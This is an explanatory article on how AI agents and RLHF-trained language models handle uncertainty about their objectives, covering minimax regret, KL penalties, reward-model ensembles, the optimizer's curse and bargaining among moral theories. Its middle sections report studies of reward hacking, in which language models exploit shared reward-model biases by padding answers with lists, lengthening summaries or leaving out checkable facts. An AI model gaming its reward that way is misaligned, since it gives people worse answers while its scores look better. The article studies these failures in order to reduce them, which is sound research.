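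The bound applies only to policies that stay in places the reference policy sometimes visits. In places it never visits, the correlation does not constrain the reward, so the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low. When Liu and colleagues measured worst-case returns, they left out trajectories that entered these unvisited places and reported separately how often policies entered them. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy.

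They also worry that a broad set of possible rewards makes the agent too cautious, so one of their versions admits only weighted sums of known features, which rules out bizarre rewards. That version's advantage shrank when they tested it on rewards with features missing from its list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that if Lavaland described terrain by its colour values, probably no reward in their linear family would be close to the right one. Narrowing the set makes an agent more useful but increases the chance of excluding the true reward.

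More data can narrow the set of plausible rewards with less guesswork. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the worst shortfall from using an inferred reward across a chosen set of environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, an error remains from whatever the chosen ones could not reveal.

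### Recent work on minimax regret

When the transition probabilities are fixed, the list of candidate rewards is short and the agent may randomize, minimizing the maximum regret is another linear program. The problem gets harder when the candidates also differ in their transition probabilities. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even one policy that minimizes maximum regret is then NP-hard if the policy must take a fixed action in each state. The proof turns each clause of a logic puzzle into an environment, so that a policy with zero regret exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

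They also built an exact search algorithm, which found the lowest regret of any method on 11 of 13 test problems and came within 0.01 on the other two. Their maintenance problems allow a fairly direct comparison with averaging because only the costs are uncertain. On the smallest of these problems, the policy for the average costs had a largest regret of 580, against a minimum of 555. On the larger two, its largest regret was 6% to 8% above the minimum. On a taxi problem, planning with an average of the candidate environments gave a largest regret of 35.4, against 12.5. Averaging therefore gave up little worst-case protection in the maintenance problems, but three versions of one task are not enough to support a general rule.

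Lutz and colleagues also let the designer prepare several policies and pick one once the true environment is known. Preparing a second policy removed all the regret in two of the benchmarks and much of it in the others.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses minimax regret during training to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Say scores run from 0 to 1, training stops within 0.05 of the best average score, and 2% of the mazes have the cheese elsewhere. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so training may accept it. Under minimax regret, an adversary picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, so always running to the corner fails. The paper proves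 that a policy within 0.05 of the minimax regret is within 0.05 of the best average score under any mixture of the same mazes, provided the agent can see which maze it is in.

Ordinary training needed the revealing mazes to make up about 10% of the total in two of three tasks, and 1% in the third. Regret-based training succeeded with 1% in the corner task. Its strongest version, which was given the best possible score for each maze, was robust in all three tasks even at 0.001%. When the same method had to estimate that score in a task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

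Maximin doesn't give the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can fail when some levels offer little reward to any policy. An adversary that only minimizes the mouse's score can pick a maze with unreachable cheese, which teaches the mouse nothing. But their own method assumes a reliable reward signal in the revealing mazes, which a designer who is unsure of the objective may not have.

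### Permanent harm and untrusted probabilities

A defender of averaging can reply that the average already counts catastrophes. In the grey-patch example, a 5% chance of −500 takes 25 points off the average, and the patches are still worth 5. If the 5% and the −500 are both right, an agent that adds extra caution seems to be counting the same danger twice.

But doubt about the objective doesn't cancel out over many attempts as good and bad luck do, so one common reason for trusting averages doesn't apply. If the patches are worth −500, every crossing loses 500, and a hundred crossings lose 50,000. The robot could stop after the first crossing if it noticed the damage and could recover from it. The case for caution is strongest when the robot can't notice the damage or can't recover from it.

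Brown and colleagues say that a self-driving car that sees an unknown object in the road should slow down or change lanes, while a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can usually carry on. Even for the car, they warn against planning only for the worst cases, since it might then never merge onto a busy motorway. Refusing to act can also do harm, and a worst-case planner will account for that harm only if its candidate reward functions penalize it.

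The other defence of worst-case planning applies when the credences are little better than guesses. The agent can then replace its single distribution over objectives with a set of distributions and maximise the lowest average reward across the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses such sets when the reward is known but the world's response to actions is uncertain. The same calculation works for uncertain objectives.

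Suppose the agent in the four-option example thinks R3's credence could be anything from 0 to 20%, with the rest split five to three between R1 and R2. The lowest averages are 5 for A, 3.25 for B, 3 for C and 6 for D, so the agent picks D, which has the highest of these. B loses its lead because it has the highest average only when R3's credence is above about 12%. If the set of distributions contains only one, this rule is the same as taking the ordinary average, and if it contains every possible distribution, the rule is maximin.

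## Does pessimism over an ensemble of reward models prevent reward hacking?

Pessimism over an ensemble of reward models reduces reward hacking but does not prevent it. Lowering an answer's score when the models' scores for it differ protects against mistakes that only some of the models make. If they all overrate the same kind of answer, their scores don't differ, and the answer keeps its high score. Experiments since 2023 have had mixed results, largely because researchers tested different kinds of pessimism against different kinds of mistake.

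### The penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it overrates some bad answers. The language model can then score higher by giving more of those answers. In a typical run, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people care about rises and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

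Developers usually limit it with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer from the trained model π, r(y) is its score and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. In this section β is the price of drifting, whereas earlier it stood for the reliability of a judge or designer.

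The best policy has a simple form:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for π₀ and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an ornate one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2 respectively. After training, the ornate answer appears 12% of the time if β is 10, 45% if β is 1 and 86% if β is 0.5. The shift is just as large if the score of 2 is a mistake, because the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved.

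*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well this protects against errors depends on how often the reward model makes enormous ones. Suppose the reward model overscores the starting model's answers by more than t with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that gives such answers one time in 10,000, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises its average score by at least 100 points with a KL divergence of about 0.002. If the probability of an error above t is instead e^(−t), one answer in a trillion has an error above about 28, and the same change in policy gains about 0.003 points.

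Kwa and colleagues prove that with the first, "heavy-tailed" kind of error, some policies can score arbitrarily high without being more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed error, optimal policies under a weaker penalty can become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

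A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of doing this. The last two columns apply these methods to two invented answers, each scored by three reward models.

| Rule | Combined score | X (scores 4, 4, 4) | Y (scores 9, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the scores | 4 | 5 |
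| Minimum | Lowest score | 4 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Average − λ × variance | 4 | −0.33 |

The mean favours Y, although one reward model may be overrating it. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overrate the answer. The variance penalty lowers the score of any answer the members disagree about, by an amount the designer sets through λ.

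Testing these rules on people would have been expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from the labels. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

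One test used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With n as high as 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, as measured by the gold model. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

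In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers flipped labels at random, which favoured ensembles. People's mistakes often follow a pattern. If many raters prefer long answers regardless of content, every reward model trained on their ratings can learn the same preference.

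An ensemble also takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one network three scoring layers and used the lowest of the three scores. In a similar test with a gold model, this worked about as well as three complete reward models. This saves memory, but it also suggests that the three complete models may not have differed much.

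### Mistakes that every member makes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the differences between ensemble members matter. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, again changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. Most of the training data came from human preferences.

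The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. In a summarisation task, the largest ones matched the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and when one overrated the winning answer, the others tended to overrate it too.

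The ensembles had five members each. With the largest reward models and the mean rule, best-of-n summaries beat the starting model's summaries at these rates:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Five members with separate pretraining | 90.0% |
| Five members with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |

The choice of rule mattered less for Eisenstein and colleagues than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean usually performed best or nearly so, and the minimum was generally worse, though the cautious rules did slightly better for summaries scored by smaller reward models. Using the minimum required giving the reward models a common zero point, which comparisons don't determine, so Eisenstein's team added a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

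None of the ensembles stopped the language model from exploiting biases that all the members shared. An assistant trained with them to be helpful came to use lists in about 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it that can be wrong.

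No choice among the three rules would have helped, because when every member makes the same error, all three pass it on in full to the language model. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount c, the mean and the minimum both rise by c, and the variance doesn't change.

A reward model used for evaluation can share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. The PaLM 2 judgements revealed more reward hacking.

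### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a game against an adversary. Each answer has a probability distribution p over its possible rewards, which could come from an ensemble. The adversary can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays for the change. The answer's effective reward is

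min over Q of [E_Q(r) + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

The solution uses the same substitution as before. Let Q\*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z is now the average of exp(−r/β) under p. The expression in brackets then equals β × KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log Z. The adversary makes it as small as possible by choosing Q = Q\*, which leaves

effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This formula is the entropic risk measure. Its value depends on β as follows:

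- When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula gives the mean.
- When β is close to zero, the lowest possible reward dominates the average of the exponentials, and the formula gives the minimum.
- If the rewards have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

In the four-option example, with the credences in R1, R2 and R3 as p, the effective rewards are:

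| β | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.75 | 7.57 | 3.00 | 5.96 | B |
| 2 | 1.37 | 3.45 | 3.00 | 4.65 | D |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.59 | 3.00 | 2.80 | C |

The agent chooses C when β is below about 0.62, D when β is between about 0.62 and about 14, and B when β is higher. Raising β alone therefore moves the agent from the worst-case choice to the choice with the highest average. CVaR produced the same sequence in the last section.

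The variance penalty is a poor substitute for the full formula when the distribution is lopsided. B has a mean of 8.6 and a variance of about 115, nearly all of it due to the possible 30. At β = 2, the penalised score is 8.6 − 115.24/4 ≈ −20.2, although every candidate objective gives B at least 2. The penalty would therefore rank B below doing nothing, even though B is better under every candidate. The full formula avoids this error because raising any of an option's possible rewards can only raise its effective reward.

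Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty, so that designers don't have to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal. With this default, a KL penalty of 0.01 would give a λ of 50, while Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling with a λ of 0.5. That difference is a reason to test the default before relying on it, although the results don't directly contradict it because best-of-n has no KL penalty. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues' paper has no experiments to settle these questions.

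It also derives an optimistic formula, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], under which uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. At β = 2, B would be worth about 26.8, close to its best possible score. This formula, which Hahami and colleagues present as the Bayesian result, depends on the special assumption that an event called "optimality" occurs with probability exp(r/β), after the rewards are shifted so that the highest is zero. They then work out which answers are likely given that the event has occurred.

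An agent that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty doesn't need such an event. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so by the linearity proof the agent can replace each uncertain reward with its mean. Uncertainty then doesn't change an answer's value.

### If the mean is optimal, why does caution help?

The linearity proof applies to the mean of a correct posterior, not to the average score of a few similar networks. A thoughtful designer would expect an answer unlike anything in the training data to be bad, since most strange strings of text are. A correct posterior would include that expectation, but five networks trained on the same comparisons may not, and all five may score the answer highly.

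Picking the highest score makes matters worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose a manager makes unbiased estimates of the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. That project is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so on average it will turn out worse than its estimate. If all the projects are equally valuable, the average shortfall is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with 3 projects and about 2 with 30, according to figures quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

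*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that test K proposed changes and keep the one that measures best. On fresh test data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard Gaussian, where K is the number of proposals. With 30 proposals, κ is about 2.04. If h is one half and s is 1, the winner appears to be 2.04 better than the average proposal but is only 1.02 better.

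Accepting only changes that look like improvements can increase the bias. Suppose a change does harm of size e and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured value will be too high by 1.53e on average.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an overestimate of the chosen option's result, and that this option may still be the best available. If every estimate is equally noisy and the options looked alike beforehand, correcting the estimates lowers the high ones without changing how the options rank.

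The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is labeled 50, which is accurate to within a coin or so. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Someone who takes the labels at face value picks the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

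Bayes' rule can fix this without any extra pessimism. The nine noisy labels average about 48.6 and vary about as much as they would from the dice alone. They therefore contain little information about which of the nine boxes is fullest, and a sensible posterior mean for each is around 49. The box with the accurate label is then the best choice.

The same calculation works for answers to a prompt. Suppose their true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Answer X has a measured score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and answer Y has a score of 4 with an error variance of 3. The posterior means are 3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4 for X and 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1 for Y. The agent picks X, as it would if it subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the raw scores. Such a penalty is a rough way to turn raw scores into posterior means. If the agent already has the correct posterior means, subtracting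 a penalty as well discounts the same error twice.

Smith and Winkler recommend this Bayesian correction. They point out that an unbiased estimate is right on average across the estimates that a given true value could produce, but the decision-maker already knows the estimate and needs to be right on average across the true values that could have produced it.

Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully solve even the problem of selecting actions that score well because of lucky errors. *AISC team report* gives two practical reasons: priors are hard to specify, and the posterior may take too much computation. Specifying priors is especially hard for a reward model because the best-looking actions tend to be far from the ones designers have data about, so the agent has to rely on its prior assumptions about how far to trust the score.

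The illusion can be large, as a related study of public policy shows. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could produce higher employment than random placement. A standard method, which fits a model to past data and uses it to predict the effect of new assignments, estimated a gain of about 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and one of the research groups has since confirmed improvements using a method that doesn't rely on such a model.

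They also prove that the illusion can survive when one model chooses the policy and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it. Both models may be accurate on typical cases but err in the same direction on cases where data is scarce, and a new policy can make such cases much more common. A second reward model trained in the same way is therefore a weak check on the first, even if its training examples are different.

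### Three tests from 2026

The most promising recent result comes from a penalty that doesn't use an ensemble. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its predictions tend to be poor on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score. Exploration research uses the same kind of error as a bonus to draw an agent towards unfamiliar situations.

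The test of the penalty used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, which wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles). Each question had a checkable answer, so the true reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. The table shows the percentage correct, first at the best number of samples for each method and then at 512 samples.

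| Test | Reward model alone: best, at 512 | Reward model with penalty: best, at 512 | Penalty alone: best, at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

Selecting answers with the reward model alone eventually gave worse results as the number of candidates grew, and the decline was severe on BIG-Bench Hard. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and a good part of it on BIG-Bench Hard. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions, so the improvement on BIG-Bench Hard means it also worked to some extent on unfamiliar material.

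But on the other two tests, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model's score gave the best results. Using the score made the results worse on those questions, and part of the penalty's success came from counteracting the score. Choosing typical answers is sensible when a language model's usual answer is often correct. It may work less well for tasks such as fiction or research, where the best answer can be unusual.

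In a separate GSM8K comparison, accuracy at 512 samples also depended on the penalty's weight, rising from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% at a weight of 0.8, then falling to 79.8% when only the penalty counted. When the penalty was based on predicting a random network's activations instead of the reward model's, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. This suggests that the penalty works best when it uses the reward model's activations to measure how unusual a response is. Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear case, that the method's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows with the number of samples.

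*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes an agent that gives less weight to a reward when several estimates of an action's long-term value disagree strongly, or when human ratings of the action do. In small grid worlds, this cut reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, and the agent still avoided nearly all safety violations when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the ratings. The method also performed better in tests with simulated walking and hopping robots.

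The ratings came from three artificial annotators, and the tests used no language model. Singha also assumes that the expected error in the reward stays below a limit that rises with measured uncertainty. When that holds, discounting uncertain rewards is bound to help. The shared preference for lists breaks the assumption, because the error is large but the disagreement is small.

The third study appears to contradict the others. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative initial training led to more reward hacking later. They first used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, on Qwen3-14B, an open language model. A setting β controls how strongly this training holds the model to its starting point. They then trained the versions with different β values further with reinforcement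 learning, using the average score of three reward models, and compared that score with accuracy on GSM8K.

Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward model's score was ahead of true accuracy, each relative to its starting value. It was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

This is weak evidence for a paradox. There were only three settings, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The gap between score and accuracy was negative for most of the training, so the score was behind accuracy. The gap fell as low as −3 million in the run with the lowest β, which suggests that dividing by a starting score close to zero distorted the measure. The later training also used a stronger penalty for drifting in the runs with a higher β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

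The proposed explanation has problems as well. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves it less room to improve honestly. But the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82 on their entropy scale), and the proof in their appendix shows that variety should increase with β. Whether a cautious start can backfire is still worth testing, with more settings and repeated runs.

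### Which mistakes a penalty can catch

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "pessimism" and "conservatism" to mean different things. Coste and colleagues lowered scores when reward models disagreed. Yu and colleagues lowered scores when an answer looked unusual. Sahoo and colleagues kept the language model close to its starting point during an earlier stage of training, then used the plain mean of an ensemble. Their result is therefore not evidence against cautious ways of combining scores.

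The reward models' mistakes also differed between the two studies. A penalty for disagreement helps when it is larger for the answers that the reward model overrates most. Randomly flipped labels affect each member of an ensemble somewhat differently, so disagreement is a useful sign that an answer is overrated. A bias that all the members have learned from human ratings produces no disagreement, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles less effective than Coste and colleagues had.

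Measuring how unfamiliar an answer is can reveal some of the errors that ensembles miss. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted answers by whether they contained any word or word fragment that would be very unlikely at that point in an answer from the reward model's training data. When none of the compared answers contained one, the reward model agreed with a gold model 75.91% of the time. For the other answers, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above chance, and these answers became more common as training continued.

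Their method gives such surprising choices the lowest possible value and leaves the scores of familiar ones unchanged. They argue that KL penalties and ensembles are less precise, since both can also discourage good answers that the reward model can judge. In their tests, the method prevented overoptimisation better than the alternatives.

Reward models can still overrate a familiar kind of answer. About 8% of the answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data contained lists, so a list would probably not count as unusual. Neither disagreement among the models nor unfamiliarity would then give much warning, and the developer would need new comparisons in which people reject lists that add nothing.

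## How would objectives bargain or vote over what to do?

Objectives can bargain or vote through imaginary representatives. Each representative stands for one candidate objective, wants the option that objective scores highest, and has power in proportion to the credence in it. This requires no exchange rate between objectives, because each representative looks only at their own scores. But the designer has to decide what happens if the representatives fail to agree, and that choice can change the outcome as much as an exchange rate would.

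### The moral parliament

In the moral parliament, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. Bostrom's 2009 example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most questions to win the ones they care about most, so the person lives selfishly but gives part of their income to research on existential risks.

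Before voting, delegates can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc of 51 delegates out of 100 would have no reason to make such deals, because it could win without the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This protects minorities and gives the majority a reason to make concessions, since each extra vote it gains lowers the chance of an outcome it dislikes.

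A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Bostrom proposed that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, while in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord keep this feature. Real politicians would notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so the designer can stipulate that they don't.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates counts too, 10% that the welfare of all animals counts, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, because theories that together have half her credence permit it. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on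 the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. Their guess is plausible, but the example doesn't include the scores needed to calculate the result.

The four-option example does have scores, and the parliament finds no compromise in it. R1's 50 delegates vote for A, R2's 30 for D and R3's 20 for B. If the delegates believe the lottery will decide, the three groups expect scores of 7.9, 2.5 and 6.6 respectively without a deal. Switching to D would give R1's delegates only 7, so they refuse.

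No other deal works either. Weighting the scores under R1, R2 and R3 by 5.72, 2.17 and 1 gives A, B and D totals of about 57.2 each, and C a total of 26.7. The no-deal lottery also totals 57.2. A deal that helped one party without hurting another would have to total more, and no mixture of the options does. Nor can any two parties gain by a private deal at the third's expense. A therefore wins with 50 votes, as it would under My Favourite Theory. The pretended lottery gives minorities influence only if they have something to trade.

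This also weakens one of Newberry and Ord's arguments for the parliament, that it finds compromises MEC misses. Suppose one option scores 10 under one theory and 1 under another, a second option scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 under both. MEC will never pick the compromise, whatever the exchange rate between the theories. But delegates who believe the lottery will decide the vote won't pick it either, because with equal numbers each side expects 5.5 without a deal, and with unequal numbers the larger side expects more.

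Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament, like My Favourite Option, can produce voting cycles. Separate votes may lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. A single vote on all the decisions of a lifetime would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. They suggest convening the parliament for decisions of a common-sense size.

### Calculating a Nash bargain

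A bargaining formula makes the negotiations precise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each moral theory as a player and use a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the option a that maximises

Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is option a's expected score under objective i, pᵢ is the credence in that objective, and dᵢ is its score at the disagreement point. Π means the terms are multiplied together. An option is eligible only if it leaves no objective below its disagreement score.

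If the agent does nothing when bargaining fails, the disagreement point in the four-option example is 0 for all three objectives. Option D's product is 7^0.5 × 7^0.3 × 2^0.2 ≈ 5.45.

| Option | Product | Product with R3 ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4.86 | 3.07 |
| C | 3.00 | 1.89 |
| D | 5.45 | 3.44 |

Dividing R3 by 10 multiplies every product by (1/10)^0.2 ≈ 0.63, so D still wins. Adding a constant to all of R3's scores also has no effect, provided the disagreement score rises by the same amount. The drawback, as with equal variance, is that real differences in stakes between the objectives don't affect the choice.

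If lotteries are allowed, the best bargain is B with probability about 31% and D with probability about 69%. Its expected scores are 6.07, 5.44 and 10.7, and its product is 6.58. Rescaling R3 doesn't change these probabilities.

The solution to the bargain determines exchange rates between the objectives. Suppose each objective's weight is its credence divided by its gain over the disagreement point at the best lottery. B and D then have the same weighted total, so an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness with those weights would be indifferent between them and would rank both above A and C. Changing the options or the disagreement point can change the weights.

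Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result, since x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. The formula therefore avoids one of the main objections to My Favourite Theory.

### What happens if the talks fail?

When two people bargain, there is usually a fact about what each will get without an agreement (the "disagreement point"). Moral theories don't really negotiate, so no such fact exists for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible disagreement points, including doing nothing, the lowest available score under each theory (the "anti-utopia point") and random dictatorship, in which each theory has a chance equal to its credence of imposing its favourite option.

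The anti-utopia point in the four-option example is 3 for R1 and 0 for R2 and R3. If the agent can't use lotteries, D wins again, with a product of 4.12 compared with 2.43 for B.

The result changes if the parliament's no-deal outcome is random dictatorship. The no-deal scores are then 7.9, 2.5 and 6.6, so D alone is worse than no deal for both R1 and R3. As shown above, no lottery can improve on these scores for one objective without lowering another. The bargain therefore stays at the no-deal outcome, which is A with probability 50%, D with 30% and B with 20%.

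Specifying only that the objectives should bargain leaves most of the decision open. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers must specify a fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit. It also describes two alternatives to Nash's formula. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, and the egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain.

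With doing nothing as the fallback and no lotteries, the egalitarian rule picks C, as maximin does. No option gives every objective the same fraction of its best score, so the rule that equalises those fractions picks B, which has the highest minimum, at 2/7 of R2's best score. The three bargaining rules therefore pick three different options from the same table, though only this version of Nash's rule uses the credences.

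### Bargaining compared with MEC

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining does much of what its supporters hope for. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories. With the anti-utopia point as the fallback, bargaining selects the middle option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, even if lotteries are available. But a version of MEC that rescales theories by their spread, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use as their main comparison, behaves similarly.

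Bargaining and MEC can both ignore a hopeless option, such as a grant application to inject rats with random chemicals. To do this, the designer has to use only options that no alternative beats under every theory when calculating the anti-utopia point for bargaining or the spread for MEC.

A bigger difference appears when an agent has several decisions to make. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce extinction risk or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one, which score the combinations as follows:

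| Combination | Utilitarian | Common-sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both choices together, they agree to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under each theory. If they bargain over each choice separately, with the anti-utopia point as the fallback, Jenny tosses a coin for each choice. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score under each theory is 0. MEC recommends the same options either way, because the values of the two choices add up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and consider it a serious fault of bargaining because any way of dividing life into decisions seems arbitrary.

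They also object to how the formula handles risk. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising Σ pᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ), which penalises options that do well under one theory and badly under another. The formula doesn't penalise factual risk in the same way, because it takes the logarithm of each theory's expected score.

Their example is James, who is torn between giving to the poor and helping animals. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, and the fallback is the anti-utopia point, the bargain is to divide the money in proportion to his credences. But by the same standard, it is equally good to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause. Few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin.

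Bargaining is usually less prone to fanaticism, since multiplying a theory's scores by a million gives it no extra influence. But with some fallbacks, an improbable theory can still determine the choice. Suppose the fallback scores 0 under both theories. A theory with 99% credence scores two options at 101 and 100, and a theory with 1% credence scores them at 0 and 1. The bargain picks the second option with certainty, because the more probable theory scores both options far above the fallback. With the anti-utopia point as the fallback, the second option would have only a 1% chance of being chosen.

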